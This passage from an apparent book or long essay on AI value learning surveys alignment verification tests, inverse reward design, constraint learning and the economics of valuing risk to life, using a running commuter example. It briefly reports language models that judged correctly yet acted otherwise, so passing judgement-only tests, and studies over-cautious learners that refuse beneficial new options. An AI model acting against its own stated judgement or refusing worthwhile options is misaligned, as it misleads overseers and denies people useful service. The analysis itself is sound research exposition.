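After the learner has settled on a reward function, someone may want to check it without repeating the whole interview. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proposes a short set of questions, something like a driving test, that a person can put to any machine. It defines a machine as fully aligned in an environment if every plan that is best by the machine's reward function is also best by the person's.

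If the person prefers course of action $A$ to $B$, a machine with weights $w'$ gives the right answer when

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) > 0$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features of a course of action. The tester can drop any question whose answer follows from the others. In one example, a machine crosses an island where the goal is worth 50, each step on land costs 1 and each step in water costs 50. Two questions are enough. The machine must prefer going to the goal over wandering on land, and walking on land over entering the water.

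The test can be short because it only has to check whether the machine's weights are good enough, not find out exactly what they are. The tester needs only one query if the machine can report its weights, and at most one query per feature if it can report only how good particular situations are. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues collected 100 preferences from a simulated person and found a six-question test that judged every machine correctly. A pilot study with preferences from real people produced a test that was 72% accurate.

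They also prove that two questions can verify that a machine is aligned in every environment with the same situations and reward function, even if the available actions and their consequences differ. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the machine would do in it. When the tester can only ask which action a machine would take, no test can guarantee full alignment, since the machine might act differently the next time.

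The guarantees hold only if the machine shares the person's features and always chooses what its own reward function ranks highest. Some of the language models described earlier correctly judged what should be done but then did something else, so they would have passed a test of their judgements alone.

The usefulness of a test for the commuters' learner would also depend on which services it covered. For the train, the bus and the 10-minute service, it would be enough to ask whether the learner prefers the train to the bus, and the train to the new service. A learner that gives safety no weight would pass the first question and fail the second, so a tester who thought only of the two summer services, and asked only the first, would miss the error. A learner that values avoiding death at \$100,000 would pass both, because it values the new service's added risk at a loss of about \$10 and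 the time saved at only \$5. But it would also accept an added 1 in 100,000 risk of death to save \$50, which a commuter with a value of \$10 million would refuse.

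## Can a learner stay safe about values it does not know it is missing?

A tester who never thinks of the 10-minute service will not ask a learner about it. Prediction has the same weakness, because a language model can account for a risk only if the risk comes up. Even *Asking Smarter Questions*, which looks for features that demonstrations leave underspecified, assumes that the learner starts with a list of candidate features. Advocates of caution think a learner can hold back without knowing what might go wrong, as long as it can tell that its evidence doesn't cover the situation.

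### Noticing that a feature is missing

Suppose someone walks to one corner of a room, picks up a key, walks to another corner and uses the key to open a chest. Only the chest is rewarding to her. If the learner's records show where she walked but not whether she had the key, nothing in them explains the first part of her trip. Maximum entropy IRL then assigns reward to places along her route. A machine using that reward would still go to the first corner even if the chest were already unlocked.

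Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a way to detect this kind of failure. Researchers usually fix $\beta$, the reliability of a person's choices, but Bobu and colleagues have the learner infer it along with the weights $\theta$:

$$P(\theta, \beta \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \theta, \beta)\, P(\theta, \beta)$$

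If her behaviour looks nearly random whatever weights the learner tries, it probably has no feature for what she is trying to do.

In their example, a robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a table. It has features for movement efficiency and for distance to the table and to a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the learner found the right weights and a high $\beta$. A real person's less steady demonstration of the same thing also gave the right weights, but a somewhat lower $\beta$. Another simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. The learner then spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of $\beta$. A robot in this position can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the demonstration.

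This would help with the cheap but dangerous private van. A learner that records only prices and times, with $\beta$ at 1, expects the commuter to refuse the van on about 5% of mornings. Ten refusals in a row are about 17 billion times as likely from someone who chooses at random ($\beta = 0$) as from the commuter the learner expects. The learner's estimate of $\beta$ therefore falls towards zero, which is a sign that the learner is missing something.

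The summer record contains no such sign, because prices and times explain it perfectly. The method can find a missing feature that influences what people do, but a background value leaves no behaviour unexplained. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that a learner can sometimes explain a person's input fairly well even without the relevant feature, especially if it considers a wide range of rewards.

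The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) could mislead a learner here. It assumes that features people consistently optimise vary little across demonstrations, while underspecified features vary widely. The robot explains which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address them. This recovered rewards significantly better than random questions did, both in simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm. But the risk of death doesn't vary at all in the summer record, so the method would treat it as fully specified and the robot would have no reason to ask about it. A designer could fix this by comparing how much a feature varied with how much the demonstrators could have varied it, but would first have to include the risk in the list of features.

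### Treating a reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design, which starts from a reward function that someone has written. Suppose Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't account for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through it. With inverse reward design, the robot instead treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants in the situations she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

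Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really has, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in her training environment. The method assumes that she writes $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

She therefore tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in training, and $\beta$ now measures how good she is at this. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

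$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

The term $Z(w^*)$ adds up the exponential for every reward function Alice could have written, and each of them needs its own plan, so nobody can calculate it exactly in a realistic problem. One approximation uses a random sample of reward functions. The other has the robot plan in the training environment with Alice's function, treat the resulting behaviour as $\beta$ human demonstrations, and run ordinary IRL on them.

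Suppose a designer who has only the train and the bus in mind gives the journey planner a reward of −1 per dollar and −0.5 per minute. The planner takes the train. By the cancellation described earlier, its posterior on the weight of death equals its prior, so it no longer treats death's absence from the reward function as a weight of zero. It also becomes less certain that a minute is worth 50 cents, since a value of \$1 a minute would have led to the same choice.

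The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Planning for the average reward would ignore it, because that amounts to planning with the mean weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the course of action $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable weights in a set $W$ sampled from the posterior:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{w \in W} w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Suppose $W$ contains values of \$0, \$1 million and \$10 million per death avoided. Compared with the train, the 10-minute service is worth \$5 more at the lowest value, \$94.90 less at the middle one and \$994 less at the highest. The planner refuses the service because of that last figure.

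Worst-case planning can be more cautious than planning with the mean. If the prior gives 99.9% to \$0 and 0.1% to \$10 million, the mean is \$10,000. The new service is worthwhile if the true value is below about \$50,000, so a planner that uses the mean books it. A worst-case planner refuses it if \$10 million is in its sample, but a sample of 100 draws has a 90% chance of missing that value. The planner can guard only against possibilities that its prior allows and its sample includes.

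### Lava that nobody mentioned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers recorded how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for lava that had never come on in training. In another, the robot had two sensors that gave the same readings on all the training terrain, but one classified lava as the target and the other as grass. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions. With two sensors, it could make the robot head for a target that both sensors recognised.

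The best evidence that a learner can avoid a danger nobody has named comes from a harder version of the experiment, which had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers about each cell, with an average and spread that depended on the terrain. The designer, who had forgotten that lava might exist, used 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target to fit a linear formula that turned these numbers into a reward. The robot still avoided lava, and the results were much like those from the simplest version. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of readings, and rewards that penalised those combinations were as likely as the one the designer had written.

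The method, like the others, did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, and was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The robot's inference was also harder, because the labels are not a linear function of the readings.

The robot needed some sign of lava in its data, even if it had no name for lava. A journey planner that uses accident reports and inspection records might detect that the 10-minute service is unusual. A planner given only "10 minutes, \$7" lacks that information, much as the classifier's output didn't distinguish lava from the three categories it had labels for.

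The test also counted only visits to lava. A robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar cell would have had a perfect score, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method avoids unfamiliar cells that would have been useful.

### Staying within what people have done

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, rely on the demonstrators' behaviour instead. Their method, CoCoRL, assumes that people pursue different goals but all respect the same unknown limits. Let $f(\pi)$ be the average features that result from a policy $\pi$, and suppose each limit has the form $c \cdot f(\pi) \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is now a threshold. If two policies respect a limit, so does any mixture of them:

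$$c \cdot \big[\lambda f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) f(\pi_2)\big] \le \lambda \xi + (1-\lambda)\xi = \xi$$

CoCoRL therefore treats every mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe and looks for the best one for a new goal. Lindner and colleagues prove that all such mixtures are safe if the demonstrations were. The demonstrators don't have to be rational, so the guarantee doesn't depend on separating people's values from their mistakes. But they must have behaved safely. If one commuter takes the private van because nobody told her how dangerous it is, CoCoRL will count the van as safe.

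They also prove that the safe set can't be any larger without further assumptions, because for any plan outside it, there are goals and limits under which the plan is unsafe even though every demonstrator behaved as well as possible.

Suppose one commuter always takes the train and another always takes the bus. The safe set then contains only mixtures of the two, all with a 1 in 10 million risk of death. The 10-minute service is faster and more dangerous than any of these mixtures, so CoCoRL rules it out, even though it has not learned whether commuters care about the risk of death. If a feature or a weighted combination of features never varied in the demonstrations, CoCoRL keeps it at the observed value in new plans.

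In practice, Lindner and colleagues allow a small margin $\epsilon$ around that value. Their features run from 0 to 1, but even a margin of 0.001 is 10,000 times the train's risk of death. It would admit a service that matched the train's time and fare but killed one passenger in 1,000, so somebody still has to know that small differences in the risk of death matter.

If the demonstrators choose perfectly, the learner can also infer from their behaviour that some plans are unsafe. Suppose a taxi that takes 10 minutes and costs \$10 has always been available. Someone who strictly prefers the train to the bus pays \$3 to save ten minutes. If her values are linear, she would pay another \$3 to save ten more. She never takes the taxi, so the learner can infer that it breaks some limit, without knowing which one. This leaves plans that are not known to be either safe or unsafe, which the researchers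 suggest as a starting point for active learning.

They tested CoCoRL at a junction in a driving simulator. In one test, it learned from left and right turns only and then had to go straight on. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then faced very aggressive ones. CoCoRL consistently drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. IRL usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. An idealised form of imitation failed at the new task and became unsafe when the other drivers changed.

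When the planner couldn't find an acceptable plan, CoCoRL stopped the car before the junction and left it there, which was safe in this simulator but wouldn't be on a motorway. The feature list also included crashing and leaving the street, so the test shows that a learner can manage without knowing the weights on these dangers, but it doesn't show that a learner can manage without the features.

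CoCoRL can work without a designer's list in small environments, where each combination of situation and action can be its own feature. "Boarding the 10-minute service" would then be a feature equal to zero in every demonstration, and the learner would keep it at zero. It would do the same with every other service that nobody had taken.

### A safety filter written by hand

Engineers building real cars have taken a more direct approach. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, which learned from about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas. It generates between 50 and 150 possible paths for the car, removes the unsafe ones with a filter and ranks the rest by a reward learned from human driving. The filter simulates the car following a path for one second and then braking, while the other vehicles brake harder. It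 rejects the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres.

On recorded scenes, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001. The human drivers had no collisions in those scenes. Both rates probably overstate the danger, because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react.

The engineers' choices mattered more during training. For each scene, DriveIRL learns from the generated path closest to the one the human took. When the team didn't first remove possibly unsafe paths, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036. When they removed the feature that measures time to collision, it rose to 0.055, even though the system had learned from hundreds of hours of careful driving.

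Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip, and the operator took over twice because of the car's behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. These distances are too short to show how much the filter helped.

A journey planner could have a similar rule, such as never booking a service with a risk above 1 in 1 million. That would rule out the 10-minute service whatever the learner had inferred from the commuters. For a danger that engineers know about and can measure, a fixed rule is simpler and more reliable than inference from unfamiliar data. But it gives no protection against dangers they haven't thought of. DriveIRL's filter checks for collisions, so it wouldn't reject a path through a puddle that would soak people waiting beside it.

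### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot planning for the worst case avoids good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The same caution could deprive the commuters of a useful tram. Suppose a new tram takes 15 minutes, costs \$6 and is as safe as the train. With time valued at 50 cents a minute, each tram journey is worth \$3.50 more to a commuter than the same journey by train. But the tram has overhead wires, which no earlier service had. If the learner doesn't know which unfamiliar features matter, it must allow for the possibility that commuters hate overhead wires as much as they fear death. It would therefore refuse the tram, at a cost of \$1,750 a year to someone who makes 500 journeys.

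Refusing a change can also lead to deaths. If the tram carried no risk, moving 500,000 daily train passengers onto it would prevent about 25 deaths a year. A learner told that death is bad would have a reason to accept the change, but only because somebody had named the feature for it.

Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome counts as neutral. Adding the same amount to the features of every option can change a worst-case planner's choice, but not the choice of a learner that plans for the average. The table gives the lowest scores of the train and the 10-minute service, relative to the neutral option, across values of \$0, \$1 million and \$10 million per death avoided.

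| Neutral option | Lowest score for train | Lowest score for new service | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train | \$0 | −\$994 | Train |
| New service | −\$5 | \$0 | New service |

If the dangerous service is the neutral option, switching to the train looks risky, because someone who doesn't mind dying would lose \$5. A cautious machine could therefore keep the dangerous service in a town that had already adopted it.

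Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The robot's starting position encourages it to stay put when it is very uncertain. The average features from training encourage it to do what it would have done in training. The third compares each course of action with the others available, using the same weights. In the commuter example this picks the train, because the train is at most about \$5 worse than the alternative, while the new service could be \$994 worse. The training average worked best in Lavaland, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice of reference point to depend on the situation.

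They also found that the robot avoided lava more reliably when it assumed the worst separately at each step. It then needed only one sampled set of weights that was pessimistic about each kind of terrain, whereas planning for a whole route required a single set that was pessimistic about every kind at once. Planning step by step makes up for having few samples, but it also makes the robot more conservative, since it can assume different values at different points on the same route.

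### Newer ways of being careful

Some recent methods apply caution during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a machine against a set of plausible rewards, those sufficiently correlated with the true one. If the designer measured the correlation on ordinary summer journeys, rewards that differed only in their weight on death would be perfectly correlated, because a constant risk of death shifts the reward for every journey by the same amount. The set would then include rewards that heavily penalise the 10-minute service. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead weakens learning wherever the reward is likely to be wrong. That protects the commuters only if the learner rates its reward for the new service as doubtful.

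*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) also infers limits from safe behaviour, for collision avoidance by a quadcopter and a swimming robot. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) propose a method that is less strict than CoCoRL. It balances caution against highly rewarding behaviour that may include unsafe steps, so it is less likely to rule out good options but more likely to choose dangerous ones.

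A learner can also ask for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), it measures how far the present situation is from the nearest one on record for the action it is considering. If the distance is small, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks. With $T$ decisions to make and situations described by $n$ numbers, the threshold is

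$$\epsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$$

For 10,000 decisions and three numbers, this gives 0.1. If one of the numbers is the risk of death, moving from the train to the 10-minute service changes it by only 0.0001, so the risk alone would never prompt a request. As with CoCoRL's margin, the result depends on someone choosing suitable units. The helper must also know or learn of the danger before giving advice.

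This approach could still solve much of the overhead-wires problem. The learner would report that the tram was unfamiliar, and a commuter could say that she didn't care about wires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to dealing with badly specified objectives. The learner would have to detect only that something was new, but the person would then have to recognise whether it mattered. To recognise that a service was dangerous, she would need its accident figures as well as its timetable.

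### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these experiments compares caution with asking and prediction on values that the learners' designers didn't know were missing. In Lavaland, the researchers added the lava themselves and knew the robot should avoid it.

A better test would use two teams. The first would record people demonstrating everyday tasks in a kitchen or a driving simulator, while secretly holding constant several things those people cared about. The second would build the learners without being told what these things were. Some learners would question the demonstrators, some would use a language model to predict their values, and some would act cautiously around anything unfamiliar. The first team would then change one thing at a time, including welcome, unwelcome and unimportant changes, and the demonstrators would judge the results. The hidden values would have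 to be minor, such as keeping a favourite mug unchipped, so that mistakes did no serious harm.

The score would have to count harm done, benefits missed and requests for help. If the cautious learners avoided unwelcome changes that neither the questions nor the language model had covered, and still accepted most of the welcome ones, the advocates of caution would be right that a learner can protect a value without naming it. If they avoided harm only by refusing almost everything new, someone would still have to say what mattered. The teams should also repeat the test with raw recordings and with short summaries, because the Lavaland results suggest that caution will fail when a summary leaves out all trace of the danger.

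## Do answers about hypothetical situations match what people value?

A learner that asks the commuters about their safety must judge how far to trust their answers. Economists have faced the same problem for decades, because governments have to put a value on things that aren't sold, such as safer roads and clean coastlines.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay \$50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay \$5 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death among them on average. Economists call the \$5 million the value of a statistical life (VSL):

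$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in risk}} = \frac{50}{1/100{,}000} = 5{,}000{,}000$$

This is the population average of $w_d$, the weight the learner is trying to estimate, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* describes it as the value a population places on avoiding the death of an unidentified person.

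Because the figure compares safety with money, it depends on how much money people have. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives averages of about \$1 million for low- and middle-income countries and between \$7.1 million and \$8.5 million for its members and other high-income countries. Poor commuters care just as much about living, but each dollar matters more to them. A machine that used these figures to decide whom to protect would wrongly treat poor people as if they cared less about dying.

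One source of estimates is wages. If a job pays \$800 a year more than an otherwise identical one and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, the difference implies a value of \$8 million. Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists fit an equation to the pay of thousands of workers:

$$\text{wage}_i = a + b\,\text{risk}_i + c \cdot X_i + \text{error}_i$$

Here $X_i$ stands for other things that affect pay, such as education and experience. If wages and risks are both annual, $b$ is the value of a statistical life. The method has the usual problems of inferring values from behaviour. Workers may not know the risks, and dangerous jobs may also be dirty or dull.

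Car prices provide similar evidence. Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, compared the prices and fatal accident rates of 112 car models from 1978 and estimated a value of about \$3.4 million per statistical life, in 1986 dollars. They had to separate the car's safety from the driver's, since cautious people may choose safer cars and also crash less.

In a survey reported in *The Value of Safety*, Jones-Lee, Hammerton and Philips (1985) asked people in Britain to imagine a long coach trip abroad with an 8 in 100,000 risk of death. They asked how much more people would pay to travel with a company whose risk was 4 in 100,000. Someone who would pay £40 more values preventing one death at £1 million. British governments have used surveys to value road safety since the late 1980s, as Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) describe in *The development of road and rail transport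 safety valuation*.

Small probabilities make such questions hard to answer, and British researchers later found that many people offered the same amount for risk reductions of different sizes. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1999) therefore split the question in two. They asked what people would pay to avoid a particular injury, then what risk of death they would accept from a treatment that spared them the injury. If a commuter would pay \$10,000 to avoid the injury, and would accept up to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from the treatment, she values avoiding death at about \$10 million.

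### Asking and watching give similar averages

The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* compares estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL), in 2022 dollars, from contingent valuation and choice experiments. Contingent valuation asks people what they would pay for a described change, and a choice experiment asks them to pick between options that differ in price and other features.

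| Method | Average value of a statistical life |
| --- | --- |
| Wages | \$8.4 million |
| Choice experiments | \$6.5 million |
| Contingent valuation | \$4.2 million |
| Consumer purchases | \$3.5 million |

In studies published since 2009, estimates from surveys average \$5.1 million and estimates from behaviour average \$5.7 million. That gap is much smaller than the gap between the two kinds of behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask people instead of watching them.

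However, the agreement depends on how researchers average the estimates. According to the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, giving every estimate equal weight produces averages of \$7.3 million from surveys and \$6.5 million from behaviour, while giving every study equal weight produces \$5.3 million and \$8.1 million. These averages leave out extreme values, and restoring the most extreme 1.4% of survey estimates would raise the \$7.3 million to \$60 million. The studies also cover different people and risks, so similar averages don't show that any one person's answers match her behaviour.

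Researchers may also be more likely to publish some results than others. The OECD cites attempts to correct for this that reduce the average from wage studies by 70–80% and the average from surveys by 90%. However, it doubts that the methods are reliable enough to use. Cutting \$5.1 million by 90% would leave about \$500,000.

Governments still have to put a figure on the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses \$14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). Its 2012 figure was \$9.1 million, based on studies of wages, and it has since raised that in line with prices and incomes. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* explains that policymakers generally prefer evidence from behaviour because the transactions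 are real. Banzhaf (2021), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, combined six reviews to get \$7.0 million, with a 90% confidence interval from \$2.4 million to \$11.2 million.

These disagreements don't affect whether a commuter should take the 10-minute service. At the official figure of \$14.2 million, the added risk costs her about \$1,420 per trip, while the service saves her \$5 worth of time. The survey average of \$5.1 million would have to be about 100 times too high before she should board. The disagreements do matter for the \$1 seat that lowers her risk by 1 in 10 million. She should buy it if the official figure is right for her and refuse it if the survey average is.

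### Valuing what nobody uses

Many people want wild places and animals to survive even though they will never see them. Economists call this existence value, and John Krutilla's *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967) introduced it to economics. If nothing someone does affects Alaska's sea otters, the value she places on them cancels out of her choices, as the risk of death did in the summer record. She may leave some evidence of that value by donating to a charity or voting for conservation. But she may donate less than the otters' survival is worth to her because she hopes others will pay, or more because she enjoys giving.

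In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans had never been there, but many presumably cared about the damage. Working for the state of Alaska, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) tried to measure this loss in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* by surveying 1,043 households across the country. They asked each household whether it would vote to pay a one-off tax of a given amount for escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. The median household would pay about \$31, or \$2.8 billion for the whole country. Exxon had settled the governments' claims for about \$1 billion in 1991.

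Exxon paid for a conference at which economists criticised the method. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, 2010), a reissue of work from that period, describes one of the best-known experiments. Researchers asked different groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average was \$80 to save 2,000 birds, \$78 to save 20,000 and \$88 to save 200,000.

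Critics such as Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) suggested that people who gave these answers were buying moral satisfaction rather than valuing birds, and that this satisfaction costs about the same however many birds are involved. Diamond and Hausman (1994) concluded that courts and governments would do better without numbers based on such answers. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* also reports the objection that these numbers could make damage assessments arbitrary.

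The same insensitivity would be a serious problem for the commuters' learner. Suppose a commuter says she would pay \$50 to remove a risk of death, whether that risk is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Her answers imply that she values avoiding death at \$5 million, \$500,000 and \$50,000 respectively. The 10-minute service becomes worth taking at roughly \$50,000, so the learner's decision would depend on which question it asked.

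The bird experiment has weaknesses too. The researchers recruited people in shopping centres and told them that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population. People who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have seen little difference between them.

### The NOAA panel's conditions

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel chaired by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to consider the criticisms. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that good surveys could produce estimates reliable enough to be a starting point for a court assessing damages, including the loss to people who never use the affected area.

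The panel set demanding conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample of people, preferably in person, and describe the proposed programme accurately. They should ask people to vote yes or no on paying a stated amount, because people have little practice at naming a price for a coastline. They should remind people that paying would leave them less to spend on other things, and that other unspoiled places exist. After the vote, they should ask people to explain their choice, and check that people understood the question and believed the programme would work. The panel would also consider a survey unreliable if people's answers didn't vary adequately with the size of the damage.

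Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) tested the last condition in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* The researchers, several of whom had designed the Alaska survey, asked Californians about paying to speed up the recovery of wildlife in the south of the state. People were willing to pay more when the damage was greater. This shows that a careful survey can avoid the flat response of the bird experiment, but it doesn't show that the amounts rose by enough. Nobody knows how much more 200,000 birds should be worth than 2,000, since someone might care mainly about whether the species survives. Risk allows a stricter test, because removing twice as much of a small risk should be worth about twice as much to a person, unless the payment is a large part of her income.

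### What people say they would pay and what they pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they actually pay. Researchers measure it by asking some people what they would pay and having others, or the same people later, pay with real money.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid. The mean ratio was 2.60, because a few overstatements were very large, including one by a factor of 25. Larger stated amounts also tended to be more exaggerated. The researchers' model predicts that someone who says \$10 would pay about \$10, while someone who says \$32.50 would pay about half that.

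Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu covered more than 130 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018). On average, people said they would pay almost twice what they actually paid (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). The gap seems to be smaller for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt put it at 21% across 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020). It was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which buyers find harder to assess.

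The evidence is mixed on whether a learner should ask for comparisons or for amounts. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that prices inferred from people's choices between products overstated what they would pay by about 10 percentage points more than prices they stated directly. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based questions, but they counted yes-or-no votes on a single price as choice-based.

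Penn and Hu found three corrections that helped. Warning people that survey respondents tend to exaggerate and asking them not to, a technique known as cheap talk, closed 41% of the gap. Telling people that their answers would have real consequences closed 95%. Asking them how sure they were, and adjusting for doubtful answers, closed 99%.

In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), Penn and Hu report that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20%. This agrees with the 41% figure, which is a share of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they would actually pay. If people say \$20 but would pay \$10, closing 41% of the gap takes \$4.10 off the stated amount, which is about 20% of it.

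The 99% figure needs more caution. A researcher might count a yes only from people who are at least 8 out of 10 sure, but could equally choose 7 or 9. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* presents this flexibility as an advantage of the method. It helps when the researcher knows what people pay and can choose the cutoff that matches, but if nobody has ever acted on a value, the researcher has no behaviour to match.

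All these studies share that limit, because they need something people can really buy or donate to. A learner would have to take a correction estimated from studies of mugs and charities and apply it to breathable air. That could easily go wrong, since *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) found that the bias depends partly on how familiar people are with the task.

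The learner also can't assume that people always exaggerate. *Valuing time and reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2005) found that Californian drivers who could pay a toll to avoid traffic valued their time about twice as highly in practice as in surveys. If a commuter who values a minute at 50 cents says 25 cents, a learner that halves her answer to correct for exaggeration makes the error larger. Sometimes survey answers and real choices may not differ at all. Johnston (2006) compared a survey in a Rhode Island village with a binding vote on the same public water project and found no clear difference. Conditions there were very favourable, because the villagers were judging a local project that they knew they might have to pay for.

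### One car for everyone else, another for me

A person can also give two sincere answers that conflict. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed Americans about driverless cars that cannot avoid killing someone. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

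Bonnefon and colleagues also asked people to imagine riding in a driverless car with a family member, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy the car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. People generally wanted others to buy the second kind but didn't want the government to require it. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. The researchers warn that the rule could increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often.

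This differs from hypothetical bias, because a real purchase wouldn't show that the moral judgement was mistaken. The participants answered one question about how all cars should behave and another about what they wanted for their own families. A learner with a single reward function has to combine the two answers, or its designer has to decide which one it should follow. A commuter's own preference seems the natural choice for a machine that books her journeys, but her view of what is fair to everyone matters more for a machine that sets safety standards for the whole railway.

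Nobody in these surveys had to sacrifice anyone, and moral choices may change when they are real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told people that a machine was about to give five mice a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. Of the people who faced this choice in the laboratory, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of a separate group who only imagined it. (The mice received no shock in either case.)

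### Do people have these values before anyone asks?

So far I have assumed... 

A commuter asked what her safety is worth in dollars might start to answer and then stop, because she has never thought about it. She may have a settled value and need time to find it, or she may make one up when asked, in which case there was no existing value to measure.

Psychologists have strong evidence that the way a question is asked can change the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1973) offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino a choice between a bet with a good chance of a small win and a bet with a small chance of a large one. They also asked the gamblers for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who chose the likely win, 87% put a higher price on the other bet. The gamblers were playing for real money, so this wasn't hypothetical bias. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995)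 argues that people often build their preferences as they answer.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then bid for the products. Those with the highest numbers offered an average of about \$56 for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest about \$16. Yet the students' bids were sensible relative to one another. For example, they bid more for the better of two wines. A commuter's answers to the learner about safety could likewise be consistent with one another even if the first figure she heard set their overall level. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so the problem is probably smaller than the keyboard result suggests.

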